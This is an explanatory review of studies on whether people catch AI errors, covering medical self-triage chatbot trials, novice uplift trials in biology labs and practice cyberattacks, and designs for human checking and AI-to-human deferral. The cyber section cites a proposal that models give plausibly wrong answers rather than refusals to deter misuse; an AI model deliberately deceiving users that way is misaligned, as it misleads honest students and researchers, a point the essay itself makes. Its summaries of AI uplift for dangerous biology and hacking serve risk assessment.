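| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
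| People with any of the chatbots | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| People with their usual sources | 47% | about 43% |

People with a chatbot were significantly worse at naming a relevant condition than people without one. They were also less likely to name a serious condition that the doctors had marked as a red flag. But they chose the right level of care about as often as the control group. A random guess would be right 20% of the time. Every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

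The conclusion in Bean and colleagues' summary that people are better off using online searches or their own judgement holds only for naming the condition. The trial found neither benefit nor harm for the decision about care, which matters more to a patient's safety.

Searching the web may not improve that decision either. In *Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians*, Levine and Mehrotra (2021) asked 5,000 American adults to assess similar cases before and after an internet search. Their diagnoses improved slightly, but their choices about how urgently to seek care did not.

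### Where the right answers disappeared

The models named a relevant condition 95% of the time on average when they had the full scenario, but their users did so only about 34% of the time. To explain this 61-point gap, Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for the conditions the chatbots had mentioned. GPT-4o mentioned at least one relevant condition in 65.7% of its conversations, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%, an average of 69%. So about 26 points of the gap arose before the user had a right answer to accept, and about 35 arose afterwards.

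The first loss came partly from what users typed. The researchers read 30 randomly chosen transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the user's first message left out information that the model needed. Seven of these users mentioned more symptoms later. One person whose scenario described gallstones never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the chatbot was likely to suggest.

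The models also made mistakes of their own. In two of the 30 conversations, the chatbot started with a right answer and added wrong ones when the user gave more details. In two others, it focused on one unimportant term in the user's message, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, a chatbot recommended calling both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

By the end of a conversation, the chatbot had suggested an average of 2.21 conditions, of which 34.0% were right. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, and 38.7% of those were right. Picking from the suggestions at random would have given 34.0%, so users' judgement added less than 5 percentage points. If all their answers came from the chatbot, a right suggestion was only about 1.2 times as likely as a wrong one to end up in the final answer.

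We can roughly estimate what fixing each problem would achieve. About half of the users whose chatbot mentioned a relevant condition went on to name one, if nobody thought of one independently.

| Change | Users who would name a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| The chatbot mentions a relevant condition as often as it does alone | 47% |
| Users recognise every relevant condition the chatbot mentions | 69% |
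| Both | 95% |

If the models had produced the right answer more often, their users would only have done as well as the control group. Users would have gained much more from recognising right answers. By this estimate, at least 43% of the total loss was a failure of communication, because the right answer never appeared, and at most 57% came from users failing to tell right suggestions from wrong ones.

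The true share is probably lower, because a chatbot may have mentioned the right condition only briefly, halfway down a long reply, which is also poor communication. Users also listed fewer conditions than the chatbots did, so they had fewer chances to match the doctors' list. Researchers could separate these causes by showing new participants only the list of suggested conditions from each conversation. If the new participants chose better than the original users, the layout of the replies would be part of the cause.

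The 95% is also a generous baseline because the scenarios clearly stated every important fact. A participant who typed in a whole scenario with both questions should have scored about as well as the model alone, but patients at home have no such description to copy. A fairer test of the model alone would give it only what a patient would write.

### Why patients have so little to go on

Two GPT-4o users in the trial had the scenario about bleeding on the brain. Both described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. The chatbot correctly told that person to seek emergency care, but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

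Lying down in a dark room is sensible advice for a migraine, so the reply would not look wrong to someone who had never heard of this kind of bleeding. The user also needed some medical knowledge to know that "suddenly" was worth mentioning. People who don't know which symptoms matter are therefore worse at both describing the problem and judging the answer, and they can't use one skill to make up for lacking the other.

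*Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* reports a similar problem. The model it tested on Japanese descriptions of symptoms repeatedly failed to recommend urgent action in emergencies. Anyone who judged its replies by how plausible and fluent they were could easily have missed this.

People don't learn much about a chatbot's accuracy from ordinary experience either. A cold usually clears up even if the chatbot misdiagnosed it, so the user never discovers the mistake. If the chatbot misses an emergency, the user may find out too late to act.

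Asking someone else would help, but many people don't. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) surveyed 297 online workers, 63 of whom had used chatbots for health information. Only 12 of the 63 had cross-checked the chatbot's answers, while 30 had followed its advice. Both rates were lower than for search engines and health websites, so these users were not especially trusting. They may have thought the chatbot's answers were not worth checking or acting on.

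Patients' opinions of an answer are a poor substitute for checking it. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a study by Zada and others in which experts and non-experts judged 94 answers that ChatGPT gave to incomplete questions like those people ask when diagnosing themselves. The two groups agreed on only 34% of the answers. In the Oxford trial, people who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to recommend chatbots for medical purposes, although they had made no better decisions.

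Still, users had some ability to judge the advice. Bean and colleagues found that people were more confident in their choice of care when it was right. One user, whose scenario described kidney-stone pain, steered Llama 3 away from its first misreading and reached the right conclusion. Another seems to have deliberately held back some information and used it later to test the chatbot's suggestions. Testing the chatbot this way takes less medical knowledge than judging the diagnosis directly, but withholding information may make its first answer worse.

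Medical training doesn't remove the problem, since wrong advice misled some of the doctors in the trial in Pakistan. But doctors at least have their own diagnosis to compare with the model's.

### Simulated patients

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so developers often test medical chatbots on simulated patients. To check whether this works, Bean and colleagues repeated their trial with GPT-4o playing the patient. They gave it each scenario, told it it had no medical knowledge, and had it consult each of the three chatbots. They ran ten conversations for each combination of scenario and chatbot, 300 in all.

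| | Real people with a chatbot | Simulated patients with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | about 34% | 60.7% |
| Chose the right level of care | about 43% | 57.3% |

The simulated patients were also far more consistent than real people who read the same scenario. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, the simulated patients chose the right level of care either every time or never.

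The simulation was always too optimistic, and it also did little to show which scenarios cause trouble. For GPT-4o, when simulated patients scored 10 points higher for level of care on one scenario than on another, real people scored about 3 points higher on average. The link was weaker for Command R+, and there was no link for naming conditions with any of the chatbots. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per chatbot, but they give no reason to rely on the simulation.

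One likely reason is that telling GPT-4o to act as if it had no medical knowledge does not remove that knowledge. The model may still recognise the right condition in a list, which real users found hardest. Simulated patients are therefore least realistic at the step that matters most for measuring how well users catch errors.

Exam questions were no better as a substitute for testing with people. The researchers gave the models 236 medical licensing questions from MedQA about the conditions in the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on these questions while people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

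Newer simulators may be more realistic. *MTDiag* (2026), a set of diagnostic conversations for testing chatbots, uses a model built specifically to write like a chatbot user. But *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) raises the possibility that such a simulator's training conversations affect how it behaves, and therefore what researchers conclude about the chatbot it tests. Anyone using a simulator should first check that it reproduces the results of a trial with people, including the mistakes those people made.

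High scores with simulated patients are weak evidence of how useful a chatbot is to real ones. *Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025) describes a chatbot that leads users through flowcharts from the American Medical Association. The chatbot followed the charts correctly in 99.1% of 37,200 tests. This is good evidence that it can interpret a clear answer, but the conversations were simulated, so the tests don't show whether a worried person would give one.

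### Newer models and chatbots that ask first

In the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, Rebecca Payne, the trial's lead doctor, says that AI "just isn't ready to take on the role of the physician". The trial can support this claim only for the models it tested, which are now more than two years old. Bean and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on performance.

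It is less clear how much a better model would help. The old models already named a relevant condition 95% of the time, so more medical knowledge could improve that only a little. It could do more for the choice of care, which the models got wrong 44% of the time. The biggest improvement would probably come from a chatbot that asks about the symptoms that matter and then gives one clear recommendation. A patient wouldn't have to know that "suddenly" was important if the chatbot asked how the headache began.

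Some recent models can ask questions before giving medical advice but don't always do so unprompted. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) tested versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude on four scripted cases, with and without an instruction to ask first.

| First reply | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Gave self-care advice before the patient had answered anything | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
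| Asked at least three questions about urgency | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

A simple instruction therefore changed the order of the conversation completely. It had less effect on safety, at least when the patient stated a dangerous plan outright. The models corrected such plans in 8 of 9 cases without the instruction and in all 9 with it. The patients' lines were scripted, so the test can't show whether real people would answer the questions well or make better decisions afterwards.

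Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a trial at one hospital in which doctors watched every chat and never had to stop one for any of the safety reasons set in advance. They corrected or added to as many as six of the chats. This is encouraging, because many of the Oxford conversations went wrong during history-taking. But the study had no comparison group, and Google's parent company paid for it. The chatbot was also supervised by experts, who could catch errors that a patient alone at home would miss.

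A much larger trial, Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, comes closer to repeating the Oxford one with newer models. According to its register entry, 6,360 adults each read one of 48 short cases, named up to three possible causes and chose a level of care. They then used either DeepSeek or a search engine and answered again. The researchers also tested four models alone and 33 doctors on the same cases.

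The entry lists the trial as completed but gives no results. The design is better than Oxford's for measuring correction, because it records people's first answers. However, the researchers excluded anyone in the DeepSeek group who finished in under six minutes, while the cutoff for the search group was three minutes. People who accept the first reply without thinking tend to finish quickly, so this rule may have removed some of the users most exposed to the chatbot's errors, which could make the chatbot look more useful than it is.

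### When a chatbot would be good enough

If a chatbot's advice were right nearly every time, it would hardly matter that patients couldn't spot its mistakes. Most people already rely on experts they can't check. Participants in the Oxford trial would have been right 65% of the time if they had followed GPT-4o's choice of care for the full scenario, far more often than people who made up their own minds.

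A chatbot is worth having if people make better decisions with it than with their usual sources, even if they never catch an error. That standard is fairly low, because the control group chose the wrong level of care more than half the time. The claim that users don't need to catch errors is much stronger, because it requires the remaining errors to be so rare or mild that catching them would make little difference.

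Both standards depend on accuracy in conversation with real patients. Testing a model on a doctor's written summary leaves out the step where the Oxford models' scores fell by 26 points. Researchers would need to recruit people who vary widely in age, education and how they describe symptoms, and preferably people who are ill. Someone in pain can answer questions that a written scenario doesn't cover, but may be too frightened to answer carefully. The model should recommend the same level of care when people describe the same symptoms in different words, which did not happen for the two people with the headache.

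Emergencies need a separate count. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 people who consult a chatbot need an ambulance. A chatbot that told all 20 to stay at home, and was right about everyone else, would be 98% accurate. A chatbot that sent everyone to A&E would miss no emergencies but would overwhelm hospitals. A trial would therefore have to report how often the chatbot recommended too little care and how often too much, and include enough emergencies to measure the first rate reliably. Even with no safety stops in 98 chats, the true rate of stops could be as high as about 3%.

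Researchers could get the most direct evidence by having doctors assess the same patients without seeing the chatbot's advice, and then following the patients for several weeks. They could then count the cases in which a doctor's correction would have prevented harm. If there were almost none, and patients generally understood and followed the advice, their inability to judge it would matter little. If corrections would have prevented serious harm, the chatbot might still be useful to the public, but its safety would depend partly on a check that patients can't do themselves.

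## Novices attempting expert work in biology and cybersecurity

Safety researchers run trials to learn whether AI lets novices do dangerous work that used to take an expert, such as making a virus or breaking into a computer network. Models now outscore experts on many written biology tests, but a test score doesn't show whether a novice could act on the answers. The trials compare novices who have AI with novices who have only the internet, using written questions, harmless materials or practice targets.

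Novices are the users least likely to notice a model's mistakes, so the trials also provide evidence about error detection. If the advice is wrong and the user can't tell, the work fails, which is desirable when the work is dangerous. A benchmark score can therefore overstate how dangerous a model is when novices use it, just as it can overstate how useful the model is to patients.

### Biology questions on paper

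In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people on eight sets of difficult biology tasks. Ten people, most with degrees in subjects such as English or film, answered the written questions, alternating between working with AI models and working with only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds, and each usually did one longer task, with or without models. People with models could consult several, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The longest task allowed 13 hours.

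Novices with models had an accuracy of just over 17%, compared with about 5% for novices without them, a roughly 3.5-fold increase. The headline figure is higher, at 4.16 times (plausible range 2.63 to 6.87), because it compares odds, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Novices with models still got more than four in five answers wrong. Many questions asked them to pick every true statement from a list of up to ten, so one slip made the whole answer wrong.

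| Test | Novices with models | Others on the same test |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 27.7% | Novices with the internet 5.1%, experts 22.2% |
| Practical work with human pathogens | 41.3% | Novices with the internet 10.4%, experts 31.0%, models alone 41.1% on average |
| Molecular biology techniques | 25.3% | Experts 32.5%, models alone 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench (general biology research) | 42.2% | Models alone 60.5% |
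| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | Models alone 10.7% on average, 21.1% for the best |

Novices using AI models beat experts on three of the four tests that experts also took. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI, while novices had up to 90 minutes.

As in the Oxford trial, models alone often did better than the people using them. On the molecular biology questions, models alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice as high as the novices using them, so the novices lowered the score by about 24 points on net. This comparison may be unfair to the novices, because 49.2% appears to be the best model's score and they had no way of knowing which model was best. On the pathogen questions, novices did as well as the average model.

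Humanity's Last Exam seems to be an exception. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model is especially valuable on open-ended questions like these, but the evidence is thin. The test had 18 questions with one participant on each, so the participants' 27.8% corresponds to five right answers and the best model's 21.1% to about four. A few participants had also found some of the questions posted online.

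In the other written tests, typically two participants answered each question, and all the answers came from the same ten people. The results therefore depend heavily on how those ten people happened to use AI.

Models made no significant difference on the longest task, where novices scored 53.4% with them and 58.2% without. Both groups had received the scientific paper the task was based on, which suggests that much of the models' benefit on other tasks came from finding information. However, an omission in the instructions makes this task's results less reliable.

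### Checks that novices could not complete

Zhang and colleagues had a language model classify what participants wrote about their work. Among those with AI, 83.1% mentioned checking a model's output at least once, 80.5% had asked a model for the answer outright, and 51.9% were unsure which model to believe. These percentages are consistent with 77 cases, more than the number of participants, so some people were probably counted more than once. The researchers also describe participants as deferring heavily to the models, which is compatible with the 83.1% figure because a single mention of checking was enough to count.

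These checks probably caught few errors. Novices with only the internet got about 5% of answers right, so they could rarely have used the same websites to tell whether a model was wrong. The law students who used the court assistant were much better able to spot mistakes, since they could usually answer the questions without help.

Participants were also poor judges of their own answers. Those who said they were 100% confident were right about 45% of the time with models and 35% without, so feeling certain was a bad reason to stop checking in either group.

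Novices may have lost some accuracy by trusting the models too little. Zhang and colleagues report that novices who deferred more to the models tended to score better, as you would expect if novices sometimes replaced a model's right answer with their own wrong one. But those who deferred more may also have asked better questions or chosen better models.

The notes contain some evidence that participants corrected errors. Models raised the share of responses that described correcting a serious error by an estimated 37 percentage points, with a plausible range of 6 to 67. This measure counts any serious flaw that a participant found and fixed, including cases where the model corrected the person.

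The study collected better data for answering this question. Participants recorded their best guess and confidence every 30 minutes, and the software logged most of their messages to the models. Researchers could use these records to count how often a model gave the right answer and how often participants accepted it or later abandoned it. The published averages show that scores with models rose over time on most tests, but an average can rise even if many participants abandon right answers.

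### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study with staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory, points out that the main barrier in biology for an untrained person is often skill rather than knowledge, so knowing the right answer may not be enough to do the work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of this. Researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet with models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. Staff gave them goals and safety training but no technical guidance, and assessed their samples without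 knowing which group had produced them.

The trial had five tasks, all using low-risk materials. Growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus formed the core workflow. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three of these tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, gives the rates for each task.

| Task | With models | Internet only |
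|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

The core result is compatible with a wide range of effects. If two more people with models had succeeded, their group would have been ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. It is reasonable evidence against a very large benefit but provides little evidence for or against a modest one.

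The other results point towards a modest benefit. After seeing the data, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and more people completed the step with AI than without it in 21 of them. These 21 results are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has also completed the earlier ones. A person who started more tasks because AI explained what to do would raise the count at several steps.

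The clearest gain was in growing cells, where people with models succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with models succeeded, compared with 63% of those without. That difference was statistically significant, but the difference among all participants narrowly missed significance.

To assemble DNA, participants had to work out which materials they needed and request them from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI models often suggested the wrong materials. Participants with access to the models made their first request sooner than those without, but both groups requested the right materials at similar rates.

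Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer or ask a useful follow-up question. This is plausible, but they did not measure how often participants received wrong advice and noticed. They also suggest that participants didn't know how to get the best from the models. About 40% never uploaded an image, for example, although a model could have commented on a photograph of an experiment. Neither explanation accounts for everything, since some laboratory skills are hard to put into words. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

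Over the eight weeks, people with access to AI models became less convinced that AI was helping them, while those without access became more convinced that it would have helped. The first group had presumably discovered some of the models' limits.

### More favourable results from the UK's AI Security Institute

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* is more positive about what novices can do with AI. In one study, non-experts with models had 4.7 times the odds (range 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a feasible laboratory plan, compared with people using the internet alone. How much this raises the success rate depends on the share who succeeded without AI, which the report does not give. If 5% did, the same ratio would mean about 20% succeeded with AI, and if 30% did, about 67%.

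This result fits well with Zhang's, because a model can write a plan almost entirely by itself. The institute scored the plans on a ten-point scale and confirmed in a laboratory that some would work. The score measures whether a plan contains what it needs, and the novice doesn't have to carry it out.

The institute also says that novices with access to a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more during the experiment were more likely to succeed. It gives no success rates for either claim. In Hong's trial, people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a real link.

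Even a strong link between model use and success would not prove that using the model more causes success. Participants whose experiments are going well reach later steps and have more to ask about, and those who have given up ask nothing. Researchers could test whether it does by randomly encouraging some participants to consult the model after every failed attempt.

### Attacks on practice systems

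*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that the research organisation RAND ran for the institute between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of the 157 participants, chosen at random, had access to AI. Some were novices and others had technical skills. Each of the three exercises was a chain of challenges that made up a complete attack.

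AI made little measurable difference to whether people finished a chain, and almost nobody finished the harder ones with or without it. On the easiest, completion was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants, but the estimates were generally not statistically significant. Novices who completed a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, but this difference was not significant either. The speed comparison excludes everyone who failed, so the novices who finished with AI may have differed in ability from those who finished without it.

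The novices improved mostly on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" and suggest that AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to continue, without improving their work throughout. Hong's participants also started more tasks when they had models. In both trials, AI seems to have helped novices start more than it helped them finish.

Half the people with AI had a request refused, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-ups. A refusal is the easiest failure for a user to detect. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that a plausible wrong answer may deter misuse better than a refusal, because it raises a person's confidence while wasting their effort, but their trial did not compare the two. Deliberately wrong answers would also mislead students and honest researchers, who are no better than anyone else at spotting them.

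### Who reveals the error

The three settings differ in how people find out that something is wrong. During a written test, they get no feedback. In a laboratory, the experiment fails, often days later. On a computer, a faulty command often produces an error message or visibly does nothing. Feedback from the task can therefore reveal some errors to users who know too little to judge the advice directly.

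Late feedback is much less useful than immediate feedback. Suppose a model's instructions for a ten-step experiment contain one wrong step, and a novice learns only that the experiment failed. If the novice changes one step at a time in random order, finding the wrong one takes an average of five to six more attempts. At a week per attempt, that would use up most of an eight-week trial. If the novice knew which step was wrong, one more attempt might be enough.

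The novice may also have caused the failure by carrying out a correct instruction badly. Blaming the model could then lead them to replace good advice with bad. Written tests don't have this problem because answering them involves no manual work.

It would be neat if AI helped novices most where errors are easiest to see, but the results run the other way.

| Setting | What reveals an error | Effect of having models |
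|---|---|---|
| Written biology tests | Nothing during the test | Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17% |
| Laboratory | The failed experiment, usually late | No significant difference in completing the core tasks |
| Practice attacks | The computer's response, often at once | Generally no significant difference in completing an attack |

This doesn't refute the idea that feedback helps people catch a model's errors. People without AI can also see when an experiment fails, so feedback could improve everyone's work and leave the uplift unchanged, or even shrink it. The idea implies only that people will recover more often from a model's wrong advice when the task exposes the error. None of the trials reports this recovery rate, *q0*.

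Comparisons within each trial are more informative because they avoid some of the differences between trials. In the laboratory, AI helped most with growing cells, where participants can often see that the cells are dying. People typically needed three attempts to succeed with models and four without, so they were presumably learning something from their failures. AI helped least with assembling DNA, although that task also had fairly quick feedback, since participants could get the DNA they had made analyzed within a day. The models were also much better at giving instructions for growing cells than at choosing materials for assembling DNA. The difference in how much AI helped may therefore reflect the quality of its advice more than how easily people could see that it was wrong.

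Zhang's coding tasks are also inconclusive. On one task, people scored 77.8% with models and 16.7% without, the largest gain in the study, but both groups scored zero on another. A program can run without an error message and still give the wrong result, so working on a computer doesn't guarantee useful feedback.

In the practice attacks, nearly everyone got stuck on the harder chains in the later challenges, so immediate feedback was not enough for novices with AI to keep correcting their mistakes. When a command fails, users don't have to detect the error themselves, but they still have to work out what to try instead, and novices may not know how.

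A simpler explanation, which fits the overall pattern at least as well, is that AI helped most where the model could produce the finished work itself, such as a test answer or a written plan, and less where a person had to carry out a long series of actions. Later evidence from RAND supports this. An agent can run commands itself, which leaves the novice less to do, and Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, conclude that by April 2026 AI had made offensive cyber skills far more widely available, even to people without special expertise.

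Yet an agent also reads the computer's response after each command and can try again. It may succeed because it does the work itself, because it gets immediate feedback, or both. The agents were also newer than the models in the first RAND trial, so comparing the two trials can't separate these causes.

The trials are therefore consistent with the feedback explanation but don't test it, because they differed in participants, models, tasks and safeguards, and none randomly assigned participants to get more or less feedback. A direct test would use one harmless task and four groups, with or without AI and with or without being told quickly which step had failed. If feedback helps people catch a model's errors, quick feedback should help most after the model has given wrong advice. If it helps just as much when the advice was right, or when there was no AI, participants are mainly using it to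 correct their own mistakes.

Hong's records could provide an earlier, cheaper answer. The researchers kept participants' conversations with the models, their lab notebooks and the results of each submission. Experts could mark the wrong advice in a sample of conversations, then count how many attempts each participant made before abandoning it and check whether a failed experiment was the reason.

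## What can replace or strengthen the user's check

A developer who finds that users miss errors can help them check, have them check only doubtful cases, or have software do the checking. The less the user has to do, the more the result depends on something else being right, such as the model's confidence or a test that someone wrote in advance.

### Prompts to think first

Having people decide for themselves before they see an AI's answer reduces over-reliance, as *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes, but they may still not improve on that answer. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had doctors use an AI's diagnosis as either a first or a second opinion. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that the doctors did better with either arrangement than with conventional resources, but not clearly better than the AI alone.

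The evidence is weaker for having users answer questions about the AI's work. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review five AI-written drafts, each with the AI's plan for writing it. Three drafts contained planted errors. Before giving feedback, some participants answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some answered questions about what would happen if a step changed, some answered both kinds, and some answered none.

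People accepted faulty drafts least often after the questions about assumptions and most often after the what-if questions, and this was the only significant difference. No set of questions did significantly better than having none, so the paper's claim that the questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance goes further than its results. The raw averages showed higher accuracy after the questions about assumptions than with no questions, but accuracy was lower once the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks. Participants rated the what-if questions as more helpful, which is another reason not to choose a design based on which one users prefer.

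### Sources and highlighted passages

Links to sources let users compare an answer with evidence, but users may misread the evidence. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology doctors 16 questions each. The doctors first answered each question themselves, then saw an answer with cited sources from an AI system called CORA. They rated whether each source supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own.

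The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They replaced 110 wrong answers with right ones and 23 right answers with wrong ones. The published counts imply that CORA was right in about 87.5% of cases, so the doctors' final accuracy was still about 5 percentage points below CORA's alone. The counts also imply that all 110 corrections were switches to CORA's answer. In the 44 cases where the doctor and CORA were both initially wrong, no doctor reached the right answer.

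Doctors kept their own right answer in only 8 of 23 cases when they thought a source supported CORA's wrong answer, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no such support. This doesn't prove that the sources misled them, because doctors who already found CORA convincing may have read its sources more generously. The study also had no group that saw CORA's answers without sources, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the sources.

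Highlighting points users to the passages most worth checking. *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (Chakraborty, 2024) describes an experiment in which 140 researchers at the consultancy Accenture wrote company summaries from ChatGPT's output. One group saw possible errors and omissions marked, and another saw no marks. *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps* (Stackpole) describes a third group, which saw the error and omission marks as well as highlights on text that matched the prompt or other information.

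The group with all the highlights caught more errors and omissions but took longer. Marking only errors and omissions gave the best balance of accuracy and speed, and MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* reports that highlighting can raise accuracy without taking significantly more time. None of these accounts gives the size of the effect. Accenture, where Chakraborty works, developed the tool. *Trusting the Tool* distinguishes following wrong advice from missing a problem that an aid did not flag. Highlights could cause more of the second error, because they may make users less likely to look elsewhere.

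### Evidence without a verdict

A Google DeepMind fact-checking study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), suggests that an assistant should show people the evidence it found without its conclusion. Online raters judged whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it up to 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence.

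They then tested nine kinds of help, most of which showed raters different parts of the fact-checker's output. The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the fact-checker's confidence was 62% or lower. The table shows these results next to those for CORA, which are calculated from the published counts.

| What people saw | Right where the AI was wrong | Right where the AI was right |
|---|---|---|
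| Doctors, before seeing CORA's answer | 52% | 73% |
| Doctors, after seeing its answer and sources | 34% | 90% |
| Raters without help | 61.5% | 71.3% |
| Raters with search results and quoted evidence | 64.0% | 79.3% |
| Raters with evidence, reasoning and verdicts | significantly below 61.5% | 86% |

Quoted evidence was the only help that raised accuracy where the AI was right without lowering it where the AI was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy most where the AI was right but also lowered it most where the AI was wrong, so it brought no significant gain overall. The candidate lists and subtasks that Shi and colleagues tested had a similar drawback, although the two-answer lists in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* did not clearly share it. Showing raters two opposing arguments made no difference, whether the AI was right or wrong, possibly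 because the raters ignored both arguments.

When the researchers returned to the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice, the evidence no longer helped. Adding verdicts and confidence scores made the raters less accurate than they were working alone.

### Giving doubtful cases to people

A confidence score can also determine which cases people see. On all 1,918 sentences, the AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and a majority vote of unaided raters 80.6%. But on the 280 low-confidence sentences, the raters were right 71.3% of the time and the fact-checker only 60.5%. When people decided those 280 sentences and the AI decided the rest, overall accuracy was 89.3%. It was 91.3% when the people also had the quoted evidence.

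Some of that last gain may have come from practice, because unaided raters in the later round brought the total to 90.3%. Jain and colleagues also picked the 62% cut-off on the same sentences they used to measure the result, which tends to inflate it. Still, the cut-off worked better than the rules Shi and colleagues tried, probably because the fact-checker's confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy.

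Dividing the work this way also removes the user's check from every case where the AI is confidently wrong. The fact-checker made about 236 errors, and only about 111 were in the 280 sentences that went to people. More than half would have gone out without anyone checking them.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) gives a general rule for dividing cases between people and an AI. Suppose the AI estimates the probability *x* that a statement is true, and its estimates are accurate on average. Following the AI then gives the right answer with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. The researchers measure how often people are right after seeing *x*, and assign a case to people only if they are right more often than the AI would be.

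To measure this, an experiment had 1,501 Americans each judge 30 statements with help from GPT-4o. At *x* = 0.57, people were right an estimated 64% of the time, compared with 57% for the AI. At *x* = 0.81, people were right 79% of the time but could have reached 81% by copying the AI. Under the rule, people should decide only when *x* is between 0.33 and 0.69. A second experiment compared this policy with others.

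| Who decides | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.3% | none |
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% | 16 seconds |

Dividing the cases between people and the AI saved more than half of the human time and improved accuracy. Showing people the AI's estimate on the cases they kept added almost nothing.

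People in the experiment also checked less when the AI seemed sure, spending about 40% less time on statements it called certainly true than on those it put at 50%. Surprisingly, this did little harm to their accuracy. Their larger mistake was overconfidence in their own judgement. The researchers estimated that correcting this would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, compared with 0.1 for correcting their distrust of the AI.

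A stronger model leaves people less room to improve accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the best division of statements between people and GPT-5.6 Sol would give people 14% of them and raise accuracy only from the model's 86.4% alone to 86.7%. Letting people decide every case would lower it to 83.0%. These predictions assume that people would respond to the newer model's estimates as they did to GPT-4o's.

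### A second model as reviewer

A second AI model can check every draft without fatigue. The AAAI-26 conference, for example, used a model to look for problems in AI-written reviews, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026). But an AI reviewer may also skip its check if errors seem rare.

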